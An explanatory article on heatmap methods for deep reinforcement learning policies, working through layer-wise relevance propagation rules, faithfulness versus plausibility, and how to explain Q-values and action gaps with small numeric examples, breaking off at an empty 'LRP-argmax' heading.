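# Layer-wise relevance propagation and attention heatmaps as explanations of deep reinforcement learning policies

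## Deep reinforcement learning policies and the heatmaps drawn to explain them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and reward. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts itself to collect more reward in the long run. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning, that rule is a neural network with many layers. These agents play video games and Go very well and can control simulated robots, but nobody can tell just by reading the network's weights why it chose one action over another.

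Heatmaps are a popular way to explain why an agent acts as it does. A heatmap, which many papers call a saliency map, is a picture of the agent's input, usually a game screen, with colour over the parts that a calculation scores as important. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces one by dividing a network's output among its inputs. An attention heatmap comes from an attention module, a component of some networks that weights parts of the image while the network computes its output. With either kind, a viewer who sees the ball highlighted can easily infer that the agent was using the ball. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the colours measure and what kind of output they relate to.

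### From screen to action

Saulières (2026) notes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that most heatmap experiments on such agents have used games for the Atari 2600, an old console. Researchers run the games in an emulator, and the agent receives only the screen and the score. A single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving, so the usual input is a stack of recent frames. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) used four frames for the agents they trained in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*.

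The stack then passes through convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters across its input and records how strongly every patch matches every filter, producing a set of coarser images called feature maps. The network in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), has three such layers: 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, then 64 of 4 by 4, then 64 of 3 by 3. Fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, turn the result into one number for each available action. There are between 3 and 18 actions, depending on the game.

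In a deep Q-network (DQN) those numbers are Q-values. A Q-value is the network's estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes a given action now and acts well afterwards. The total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the next reward and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a point won a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point won immediately. Apart from occasional random moves during training, a DQN agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

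Actor-critic methods give the network two kinds of output. The actor outputs a probability for each action, and the critic outputs a single number, the state value, which estimates how good the situation is without assuming a particular next action. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, typically put both on top of one convolutional network and shared every layer below the outputs. In their algorithm, A3C, many copies of the agent play in parallel and update the shared weights independently. A2C, as OpenAI describes it, instead waits for every copy to finish its stretch of play and averages over them. PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, removes the incentive to shift an action's probability too far in one round of updates, but on Atari it used the same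 network design as A2C. These methods are therefore close to interchangeable for drawing heatmaps. They all produce action probabilities and a state value to explain, whereas a DQN produces Q-values.

The advantage of an action links the two families. It is the action's Q-value minus the state value, that is, how much better the action is than the average action. Wang and colleagues built a network that estimates state value and advantage in separate streams and adds them to get Q-values. They drew a heatmap for each stream on the driving game Enduro. The state-value map marked the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the score display. The advantage map was nearly blank on an open road but showed strong highlights when a car was directly in front. The example covers only two moments of one game, so it doesn't show how the agent behaves in general, but it does show that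 one network can yield very different heatmaps for the same frame, depending on which output a researcher chooses to explain.

In the game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found that the gap between the best and second-best Q-values averaged roughly 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. They raised this as a problem for training, but it is also a problem for explaining an action by its Q-value, since the runner-up action would have almost the same value. A heatmap of the chosen action's Q-value may therefore be quite accurate and still show almost nothing about why the agent chose that action over the runner-up.

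### What a heatmap adds to watching the game

The case for heatmaps is that two agents may play alike for different reasons. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) created such a situation in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* by adding "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. For some agents the hints encoded the move that a strong expert agent would make, and for control agents they were random. All the agents learned to imitate the expert, and all reached or beat human baseline scores. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart from their play, but heatmaps made by blurring parts of the screen showed a clear difference between the groups in all three games. Because the researchers had added the hints themselves, they knew what a correct heatmap should show, which is rare in this literature.

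Their account of a Pong agent is more typical. The agent won over 95% of its games, often with a "kill shot" that the built-in opponent could not return. Watching it play, the researchers first thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high. In the heatmaps, however, almost nothing mattered as the ball approached except the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball", so they concluded that the agent had memorised a winning sequence against a predictable opponent.

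That may be right, but this agent had a memory that carried information between frames, and the blur affected only the current frame. An agent that had worked out the ball's path a few frames earlier could produce the same map. The map gave the researchers a useful new hypothesis but did not by itself show whether it was true. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers use heatmaps of game-playing agents and reported that the explanations researchers draw from them are often unfalsifiable and can be highly subjective.

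Policies are harder to explain with heatmaps than image classifiers are, partly because an action has no location on the screen. If a classifier outputs "dog", a viewer can at least check whether the heatmap highlights the dog. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), who set out the gradient heatmap for classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, expected the important pixels to correspond to the object's location. In Pac-Man, the reason for moving right could be any of several objects, a combination of them, or the absence of a threat, and whether the move is good depends on rewards that may arrive much later.

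A frame is also one step of a long episode, and the agent's actions help decide which frames come next. Greydanus and colleagues describe an agent playing Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, that repeatedly aimed the ball at one part of the wall to tunnel through it. The heatmap for its state value highlighted the far left of the wall for about 70 frames. A single picture would not have revealed a plan of that length, and someone had to choose which frames to print. Few researchers have tried to explain such sequences. Saulières counted only 13 works that do, compared with 176 that explain a policy as a whole and 90 that explain individual actions, 32 of those with heatmaps.

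### Different heatmaps, different questions

A gradient map shows how a tiny change to each pixel would alter the output. Simonyan and colleagues reasoned that even a very complicated function is roughly linear near any particular image, so output ≈ w·image + b, where w holds the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. The pixels with the largest derivatives are those where a small change affects the output most. Grad-CAM, a related method, produces a coarser map from the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that the method averages the gradients over each feature map, uses the averages as weights to add the maps together, and keeps only the positive part.

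A perturbation map shows how much a network's output changes when a region of its input is altered. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small patch of the frame, run the network again, and take half the squared difference between the old and new action scores as the importance of that patch. They repeat this at points five pixels apart across the frame, and do the same separately for the state value.

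Object-based methods remove whole objects instead of patches. Iyer and colleagues find each object on a Ms. Pac-Man screen by matching it to a template, paint over it in the background colour, and subtract the new Q-value of the chosen action from the old one. A positive result means that the object's presence raises the expected reward, and a negative result means that its presence lowers that reward.

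Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides one of the network's output values, such as the Q-value of the chosen action, among the input pixels. It works backward layer by layer, splitting each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it. These shares are called relevance, and the splitting rules are meant to keep their total the same in every layer.

An attention heatmap shows how much weight an attention module gave each region of the image. The network computes these weights as it runs, so the heatmap can be drawn without altering the image or tracing the output back through the network. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent by Mott and colleagues that queries the screen through such a module before it acts. But the weight on a region does not show how later layers use the information from it.

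These measures can differ widely without any of them being mistaken, because they quantify different things. Suppose a network computes a Q-value as 2x + 3y, and that x is 5 and y is 1, which makes 13. The gradient is 2 for x and 3 for y, so y looks more important. Setting x to zero lowers the Q-value by 10 and setting y to zero lowers it by 3, so by removal x is far more important. LRP also gives x a relevance of 10 and y a relevance of 3. Now suppose instead that the output is the larger of two inputs, both equal to 4. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a perturbation map scores both at zero, while LRP, if it conserves the total, still assigns them a total of 4 units of relevance.

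Removing an object to see what changes does not always explain the particular action either. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess position in which Stockfish traps Black's rook and queen with a bishop move. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the value of every move, so the methods of Greydanus and Iyer both mark it as important. Puri and colleagues' alternative, SARFA, converts Q-values into relative preferences among moves. It gives a piece a high score only if removing that piece lowers the preference for the chosen move and leaves the ranking of the other moves mostly unchanged.

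### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is how well a heatmap reflects what the network computes, and plausibility is how reasonable the heatmap looks to a person. A heatmap can have either quality without the other, but the literature sometimes fails to distinguish them. Surveys use their own terms for the distinction. Cheng and colleagues define fidelity as closeness to the agent's true policy, while Saulières contrasts fidelity with "persuasibility", which concerns whether users are satisfied.

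*Robust Dual View Deep Agent*, a 2018 paper on game-playing agents, judged its gradient maps by whether they looked plausible. The maps highlighted the area around the monster in a shooting task and areas near medical kits in a health-gathering task, which the paper took as a sign that the network had learned reasonably. It may have, but a game screen contains few objects, and nearly all of them matter to some sensible strategy. A method that only picked out conspicuous objects would therefore often produce equally plausible maps, whatever the network was doing.

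Puri and colleagues were more systematic. They asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles and scored each heatmap method by its agreement with them. This still measures plausibility. If a chess program finds the right move in a way no human would, a faithful map of its computation should disagree with the experts. Similarly, Greydanus and colleagues turned to blurring partly because people found gradient maps hard to interpret, but a messy map can still be accurate, since the network itself may be messy. They also had a technical argument, that following a gradient tends to lead away from realistic images.

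Choosing heatmap methods because they produce sensible-looking pictures risks rejecting the ones that could lead to the discoveries people hope to make. The heatmap that exposed the hint-pixel agents was useful because it looked wrong for a player of Breakout. Tests of faithfulness therefore need a criterion other than a viewer's approval. According to Cheng and colleagues, the common approach is to remove what the explanation marks as critical and see whether the agent's performance falls. User studies instead measure what people come to believe or predict after seeing the heatmap.

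### Two senses of "attention"

The loose use of the word "attention" makes this harder to understand than it needs to be. Wang and colleagues use gradients to conclude that a stream of their network "pays attention" to the road. Iyer and colleagues use the phrase both for gradient maps and for object masking, and Greydanus and colleagues say that an agent "attends" to any part of the image that changes its output when blurred. In this loose sense, attention is a metaphor for importance, by whichever measure the researcher used.

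Strictly, "attention" refers to a module whose weights can be printed out. Saulières notes that heatmaps can also be called attention maps, and this looser usage shows in the survey's own classification, which includes a 2019 LRP paper by Huber, Schiller and colleagues among its 15 works on attention mechanisms. It is better to reserve "attention heatmap" for a picture of an attention module's weights, to call a picture made by LRP a relevance map, and to use "heatmap" for every kind. The Enduro pictures show where small changes to pixels would alter the advantage or the state value, and the network that produced them has no attention module, so they are not attention heatmaps in this sense.

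## How layer-wise relevance propagation divides an output among the inputs

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation and applied it to image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They wanted to write a classifier's output as a sum with one term per pixel, positive where the pixel is evidence for the class and negative where it is evidence against. Huber, Schiller and André note in *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* that the method can also be applied to any deep reinforcement learning agent once someone picks a single output to explain, such as the Q-value of moving left.

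### Passing relevance backwards

The program first runs the network on a frame and stores the activation of every neuron. It then gives the chosen output a relevance equal to its own value, so a Q-value of 7 means 7 units to divide. From there it works backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron j splits its relevance Rⱼ into messages, one for every neuron i that fed into it. If R(i←j) is the message from j to i, a neuron must pass on everything it holds:

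Σᵢ R(i←j) = Rⱼ

The relevance of a neuron in the lower layer is the total of the messages that reach it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ R(i←j)

Conservation follows from these two equations. Adding up the relevance of the whole lower layer means adding up every message between the two layers, and it makes no difference whether one groups the messages by receiver or by sender:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ R(i←j) = Σⱼ Σᵢ R(i←j) = Σⱼ Rⱼ

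The same holds for each following pair of layers down to the pixels, so the pixels' relevances add up to the output. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current entering each junction equals the current leaving it.

The equations don't fix the size of each message. Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints, and they note that different algorithms with different results can satisfy them. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, give two absurd examples that conserve relevance perfectly. One map spreads the output evenly over all pixels, and the other puts all of it on the first pixel. Whatever we learn about a network from a relevance map must therefore come from the rule that sets the size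 of each message.

The basic rule sets them by what each neuron contributed when the network ran. Neuron i, with activation xᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢⱼ, adds zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to the sum zⱼ inside neuron j. The rule is

R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

A neuron that contributed three quarters of the sum gets three quarters of the relevance. If a neuron's contribution had the opposite sign to the sum, its share of the relevance has the opposite sign to the total relevance being divided.

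### A network small enough to do by hand

Suppose an agent receives two numbers, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and has two hidden neurons and two actions. ReLU, the usual activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + 0.5x₂) = 4

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂) = 3

Q(left) = h₁ + h₂ = 7

Q(right) = 2h₁ − h₂ = 5

The agent goes left. To explain Q(left), the basic rule starts with 7 units of relevance at the output and divides them according to the hidden neurons' contributions, giving 4 to h₁ and 3 to h₂. In h₁, x₁ contributed 3 and x₂ contributed 1, so the 4 units split into 3 and 1. In h₂, x₁ contributed −1 and x₂ contributed 4, so the 3 units split into −1 and 4. In total, x₁ gets 3 − 1 = 2 and x₂ gets 1 + 4 = 5. The relevance map is (2, 5), which adds up to the original 7.

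The hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ contributed 8 and −3 to Q(right), and these contributions are their relevances. The relevance of h₁ splits into 6 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The relevance of h₂ splits into 1 for x₁ and −4 for x₂. The share for x₁ is positive because x₁ reduced the activation of h₂, and h₂ counts against Q(right). Adding the shares for each input gives the map (7, −2), which sums to 5.

The z-plus rule instead passes relevance back only along positive contributions. This changes nothing at the output of Q(left), where both contributions are positive, but inside h₂ all 3 units now go to x₂, so the map becomes (3, 4). For Q(right), all 5 units go to h₁, which splits them three to one between x₁ and x₂, giving (3.75, 1.25).

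A more drastic option is to follow only the largest contribution into each neuron, as Huber and colleagues do in the convolutional layers of game-playing agents. Suppose the output splits as before, but each hidden neuron passes all its relevance to its largest contributor. Then h₁ passes 4 to x₁ and h₂ passes 3 to x₂, so the map for Q(left) is (4, 3).

Layer-wise relevance propagation can therefore divide the same output, from the same network and input, into (2, 5), (3, 4) or (4, 3). All three add up to 7, but the last reverses the ranking of the inputs, so a viewer can't use conservation to determine which input mattered more.

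### ReLUs and biases

LRP has no separate step for the ReLU. Bach and colleagues point out that once a neuron's relevance is fixed, its activation function doesn't affect how that relevance is divided among the inputs. The function still matters indirectly, because it determines the neuron's activation and therefore how much relevance the neuron receives from the layer above.

A neuron that the ReLU has set to zero contributes nothing to the next layer, so under the basic and z-plus rules it receives no relevance and passes none down to the pixels. This can be misleading in a game. For example, a Pac-Man agent might have a neuron that responds to a nearby ghost and lowers the value of moving towards it. When the corridor is empty, the neuron outputs zero, so no relevance reaches the corridor through it, even though the absence of a ghost may be the reason the move is good.

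A neuron's bias, the constant it adds to its weighted inputs, breaks exact conservation. If zⱼ includes a bias bⱼ, the messages under the basic rule add up to Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ) instead of Rⱼ. With contributions of 3 and 1 and a bias of 1, the inputs receive four fifths of the relevance and the rest goes to the bias. With a bias of −1, they receive four thirds of it, more than the neuron had. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the difference over the inputs if necessary. Huber and colleagues leave the bias out of the denominator, so that the inputs receive all the relevance. This restores conservation, but it also credits the pixels with a constant that the network adds regardless of what is on the screen.

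### The other rules and what they are for

The basic rule misbehaves when large contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron with relevance 1 has inputs contributing 10 and −9.9, the rule sends 100 to one and −99 to the other. The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero:

R(i←j) = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

The ε term damps weak and noisy contributions but loses some relevance, and a very large ε would absorb all the relevance. Researchers choose quite different values. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses 0.001, while Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016) scales ε to the layer, setting it to a quarter of the typical size of the sums in the middle layers of a large image classifier.

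The alpha-beta rule avoids cancellation by handling positive and negative contributions separately. With zᵢⱼ⁺ and zᵢⱼ⁻ for the positive and negative parts,

R(i←j) = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, where α − β = 1

Some papers, including the original one, write the rule with a plus sign and require α + β = 1, which only reverses the sign of β. In the form with a minus sign, a larger β produces more negative relevance. The rule conserves relevance only if the neuron receives both positive and negative contributions, because otherwise one of the fractions has a denominator of zero.

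Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule, R(i←j) = zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁺ · Rⱼ. It is simple and stable, and for a positive output it never produces negative relevance. Huber and colleagues count this as an advantage because the map contains no contradictory evidence. But the rule leaves out any contradictory evidence the network had, and it may well have had some, as with x₁ for h₂ above.

Q-values also pose a difficulty because they can all be negative, whereas the class score of a recognised object seldom is. An agent about to lose a point in Pong may expect a negative total whatever it does. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, warn that a negative output can flip the sign of every relevance below it. If Q = 2h₁ − 3h₂ with h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 3, then Q is −1, and z-plus assigns all of that −1 to h₁, even though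 h₁ raises Q.

The pixels need a rule of their own. Hidden activations after a ReLU are never negative, and zero means that the neuron is off, but a pixel value of zero may just mean black. In the Atari agents that Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, black was zero and would have received no relevance under z-plus. They switched to the w² rule at the lowest layer, which ignores the pixel values and shares relevance by squared weight. The bounded-input rule, or z-B rule, uses the range of possible pixel values instead. If pixels run from a (at most zero) to b (at least zero), the share of pixel i is proportional to

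xᵢwᵢⱼ − a·wᵢⱼ⁺ − b·wᵢⱼ⁻

For a positive weight, this measures how far the pixel is above its lowest possible value, and for a negative weight, how far it is below its highest. A black pixel can therefore receive relevance if a bright pixel in its place would have lowered the neuron's activation. In Montavon's *Tutorial*, a map for a handwritten 3 has two red bars in the empty background beside the digit, where extra ink would have turned it into an 8.

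The table applies each rule, including two not yet described, to the neuron h₂, which has 3 units of relevance to pass on. The gamma rule strengthens positive weights without discarding negative ones, and it approaches z-plus as γ grows, as *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) notes. The flat rule gives every input the same share.

| Rule | What sets the share of input i | To x₁ and x₂ |
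|---|---|---|
| Basic | xᵢwᵢⱼ | −1 and 4 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | xᵢwᵢⱼ, with ε added to the total | −0.75 and 3 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | positive and negative parts of xᵢwᵢⱼ, separately | −3 and 6 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) | −0.43 and 3.43 |
| z-plus | positive part of xᵢwᵢⱼ | 0 and 3 |
| w² | wᵢⱼ² | 0.6 and 2.4 |
| Flat | the same for every input | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Bounded-input, range 0 to 3 | xᵢwᵢⱼ − a·wᵢⱼ⁺ − b·wᵢⱼ⁻ | 1 and 2 |

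Raising x₁ lowers h₂, yet depending on the rule x₁ receives anything from −3 to 1.5.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

In a 2015 paper, Montavon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original method, described the early choice of rules as mostly heuristic. They proposed deep Taylor decomposition to justify the rules.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function from its slope at a reference point. If the function is zero at the reference point x̃, then f(x) is roughly the sum of one term per input, the slope for that input times (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ). Each term can serve as that input's relevance. Finding a good zero point for a whole network is slow and may not succeed, so the method does a separate small expansion for each neuron. The rule for dividing relevance then depends on which zero point one picks.

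For example, the neuron h₂ has the weighted sum −x₁ + 2x₂, which is zero whenever x₁ is twice x₂, and its actual input is (1, 2). The z-plus rule leaves x₁ unchanged, since its weight is negative, and lowers x₂ until the sum reaches zero at (1, 0.5). Only x₂ has moved, by 1.5, and its weight is 2, so x₂ gets 3 and x₁ gets 0. The w² rule uses the zero point nearest to the input by straight-line distance, (1.6, 0.8), which gives 0.6 to x₁ and 2.4 to x₂. The basic rule uses (0, 0), which gives −1 to x₁ and 4 to x₂.

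This derivation makes the rules easier to argue about, because each rule compares the actual input with a different alternative in which the neuron is off, and one can ask whether that alternative is sensible. But it doesn't show which alternative is right, and it rests on conditions that a trained agent may not meet. It requires biases that are zero or negative. The 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues recommends enforcing this during training, which isn't possible for an agent that has already been trained. The derivation also treats each neuron's relevance as its activation times a positive constant, although below the top layers that factor is only approximately constant.

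### Why one network gets several rules

Early users of LRP applied one rule to every layer. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the problems this caused in VGG-16, a deep image classifier, using a photograph of a cat and a dog. The basic rule gave a noisy, overly complex map, while the alpha-beta rule gave clean maps that highlighted much the same areas for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog". In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) attribute this similarity to the repeated use of the z-plus rule.

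The usual remedy is to mix rules by depth. Near the output, where the network selects a class or action, practitioners use the basic or epsilon rule, which keeps negative contributions and so helps distinguish one output from another. They use alpha-beta or gamma in the convolutional layers to suppress noise, and the flat or bounded-input rule at the pixels. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses epsilon, gamma and bounded-input, in that order from output to input. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) likewise uses the basic rule for the upper layers and epsilon for the middle.

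For years, such choices were justified largely because the pictures looked better. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) supports α = 2 and β = 1 because they produce "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", which is a claim about plausibility. Kohlbrenner and colleagues instead measured the fraction of positive relevance that fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object. They found that a mix of rules increased this fraction on two large image collections. They had first checked that covering the object lowered the classifier's score more than covering the background did, so a faithful map should concentrate on the object.

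That is reasonable evidence for image classifiers, but it transfers poorly to policies because no one can draw a box around the pixels that should explain a move to the left. The best mixture also seems to vary between networks. The 2017 tutorial reports that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on one classifier, CaffeNet, while z-plus was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. It also reports that LRP tends to spread relevance over too many neurons in fully connected layers, and recommends using few such layers. Anyone who applies an LRP recipe from image classification to an Atari agent is assuming that it works there too, which these results don't test.

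### Explaining the gap between two actions

For the classifiers that Bach and colleagues had in mind, an output of zero means maximal uncertainty, a positive output means the object is present, and a negative output means it is absent. Dividing the output's distance from zero among the inputs therefore explains the decision. A Q-value of zero does not separate one decision from another in this way. In the small network, both actions have values well above zero, and the agent goes left because that action's value is 7 and the other's is 5.

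The gap Q(left) − Q(right) has a meaningful zero, because it is zero exactly when the agent is indifferent between the two actions. We can explain the gap by adding an output neuron that computes it, here −h₁ + 2h₂ = 2. The basic rule assigns −4 to h₁ and 6 to h₂. Between the two inputs, the −4 splits into −3 and −1, and the 6 splits into −2 and 8. Summing for each input gives the map (−5, 7).

This differs from the map for Q(left) alone, which was (2, 5). x₁ favours going right, because it adds 2 to Q(left) but 7 to Q(right). The map for Q(left) gives both inputs positive relevance, so a viewer would naturally think that both favoured going left. Removing each input in turn confirms that x₁ favours right and x₂ favours left. With x₁ set to zero, Q(left) is 5 and Q(right) is −2, so the preference for left grows. With x₂ set to zero, Q(left) is 3 and Q(right) is 6, so the agent goes right.

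A shortcut with the basic rule is to subtract one action's map from the other's, which again gives (2, 5) − (7, −2) = (−5, 7). Kohlbrenner and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues both note that, in a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient. The shortcut therefore works because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. With the z-plus rule, the two methods give different maps. Subtracting the two actions' maps gives (−0.75, 2.75), while applying z-plus to the new output neuron discards h₁'s negative contribution and gives (0, 2). Both add up to 2, and I know of no reason within the rule to prefer either.

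Explaining the gap between two actions' values matters most when the best two are nearly equal, as in Seaquest. With more than two actions, the analyst has to choose which action to compare against, and different choices can give different maps. For actor-critic agents, the same subtraction works on the scores that the network converts into action probabilities.

### Relevance, gradients and removal

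The gradient of Q(left) is 2 for x₁ and 2.5 for x₂, so raising x₁ by 0.1 would raise the Q-value by 0.2. These gradients don't add up to 7, and they don't have to. The 2017 tutorial uses the example of a car detector, where the gradient shows what would make the image more or less a car, while relevance shows what makes it a car.

The contrast is weaker than it sounds for the basic rule, because its map is the gradient times the input (2 × 1 and 2.5 × 2). The contrast is sharper for z-plus, as another example from the tutorial shows. A small ReLU network can compute the larger of two positive inputs as ½[ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)]. The gradient times the input is (4.1, 0) at (4.1, 3.9) and jumps to (0, 4.1) at (3.9, 4.1), while the z-plus map moves only from (2.15, 1.95) to (1.95, 2.15). This smoothness makes a sequence of game frames much easier to watch, but the z-plus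 map does not show that a small change in the smaller input would have no effect on the output at either point.

An input's relevance can also differ from the effect of removing it. In the small network, x₂ has a relevance of 5 for Q(left), but setting it to zero lowers the value by only 4, because h₂ reaches zero before x₂ does and can't go lower. Under some rules, an input can even receive relevance without affecting the output, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂) always equals x₁ when the inputs are non-negative, so x₂ has no effect. When both inputs are 1, z-plus still gives x₂ half of the relevance, because it ignores the subtracted term, which cancels x₂'s contribution to the first.

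In LRP, an input is "relevant" if it received a share of a particular output under a particular propagation rule. This doesn't mean that the agent would have acted differently without that input, or that the input favoured the chosen action over the others.

The displayed colours carry even less information, because Bach and colleagues divide each map by its largest absolute value before colouring it, as do Lapuschkin and colleagues for their Atari agents. After this scaling, the pixel values no longer add up to the Q-value, and the brightest red may represent far less relevance in one frame than in the next. Bach and colleagues suggest scaling a set of images by a common maximum when the relative amounts of relevance matter.

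## Applying relevance propagation to reinforcement learning agents

Relevance propagation has to start from a single number, but a trained agent outputs several. Lapuschkin and colleagues start from the highest Q-value, which belongs to the action a DQN agent takes. However, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps For Explaining Atari Agents* that the outputs of value-based agents encode the value of the current state as well as the value of each action in it.

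### Which number to explain

A state-value map shows which parts of the input contributed to the network's estimate of the state's value. In an actor-critic agent, the critic produces this estimate only to guide learning, and the trained agent doesn't use it to choose actions. A map of the critic's output therefore can't explain an action, though it can show what the layers the critic shares with the actor have learned to detect.

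The actor has a different problem because its outputs are logits, unrestricted scores that the network then turns into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two actions, logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 73% and 27%, and so do logits of 12 and 11. For the first action's logit, LRP divides 2 units of relevance in one case and 12 in the other. If the extra 10 came from a hidden neuron that responds to the score display and feeds both actions equally, most of the relevance would fall on the display, even though it would have no effect on the policy. Explaining the difference between the two logits avoids this because the shared part cancels. The difference also has a clear meaning, since it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

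A third option is to start from hidden neurons. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) does this to compare A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a DQN variant that predicts a distribution of returns. These agents have different outputs but identical layers up to the last hidden one. The method passes relevance from the output to that layer and keeps the smallest set of neurons that holds at least 90% of it. It then gives each of these neurons one unit of relevance and traces it to the pixels separately, which produces one map per neuron. It weights each map by the relevance its neuron received from the output, and sums the result over the pixels of each object, such as the ball or the paddle.

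Under these propagation rules, doubling a neuron's relevance doubles everything it passes down, so the weighted maps add up to the map that a single pass from the output would give, minus the contributions of the neurons left out. Computing the maps separately makes it possible to examine each neuron on its own. In A2C and PPO, however, the actor and critic share that last layer, so a neuron's map shows what activates the neuron but not whether the actor or the critic uses it more.

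### Splitting a Q-value in a dueling network

The dueling network of Wang and colleagues, which computes state value and advantage in separate streams, makes the mixture inside a Q-value explicit. With V for the state value, A for the advantage output and N for the number of actions,

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (1/N) Σᵢ A(s, aᵢ)

Tracing V and A back separately would produce two maps that don't add up to the Q-value, because of the last term. Huber and colleagues therefore group the last two terms into a centred advantage, A′, which is how far the action's advantage output lies above the average over all actions. That leaves Q = V + A′, which has the form of a neuron with two inputs, and they apply the z-plus rule to it. Writing V⁺ and A′⁺ for the two numbers with negative values replaced by zero, the shares are

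to the state value: V⁺ / (V⁺ + A′⁺) · Q

to the advantage: A′⁺ / (V⁺ + A′⁺) · Q

| State value | Centred advantage | Q-value | Relevance to state value | Relevance to advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | −1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| −5 | 1 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| −5 | −1 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, 10 of the 11 units of relevance go to the state value, so most of the map is unrelated to the action. The imbalance can be larger in real agents. Wang and colleagues found an average state value of 15 in Seaquest, and at that value a centred advantage of 0.04 would receive less than 0.3% of the relevance.

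Even the single unit of relevance that reaches the advantage stream doesn't only reflect why the agent preferred one action over the others. The rule assigns all of it to the chosen action's advantage output and none to the other actions' outputs. If two actions have advantage outputs of 21 and 19, the centred advantage of the better one is 1, but the next step divides that 1 according to what produced the 21, much of which may also have produced the 19. Starting the propagation from the difference between the two Q-values solves both problems, because the state value and the average cancel and only the difference between the two advantage outputs remains.

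The rows with a negative centred advantage can't arise for the action with the highest Q-value, since the largest of several numbers is never below their average. They matter when someone asks why the agent did not choose another action. In the second row, the map for the rejected action comes entirely from the state value. Any other below-average action would get the same map multiplied by a different constant, so the two maps would look identical once the program had scaled the colours. In the fourth row, no relevance passes down and the map is blank. Huber and colleagues accept this on the grounds that there is no evidence in favour of the action.

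The third row shows how a negative output can flip the sign of the relevances under z-plus. The advantage raised the Q-value by 1, yet its stream receives the whole −4, and every pixel gets zero or negative relevance. The absence of negative relevances, which Huber and colleagues count as a strength, is therefore guaranteed only while the Q-value is not negative. If the state value fell from −0.9 to −1.1 while the centred advantage stayed at 1, the Q-value would go from 0.1 to −0.1 and every relevance would change sign, even though the agent's preference had not.

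### LRP-argmax

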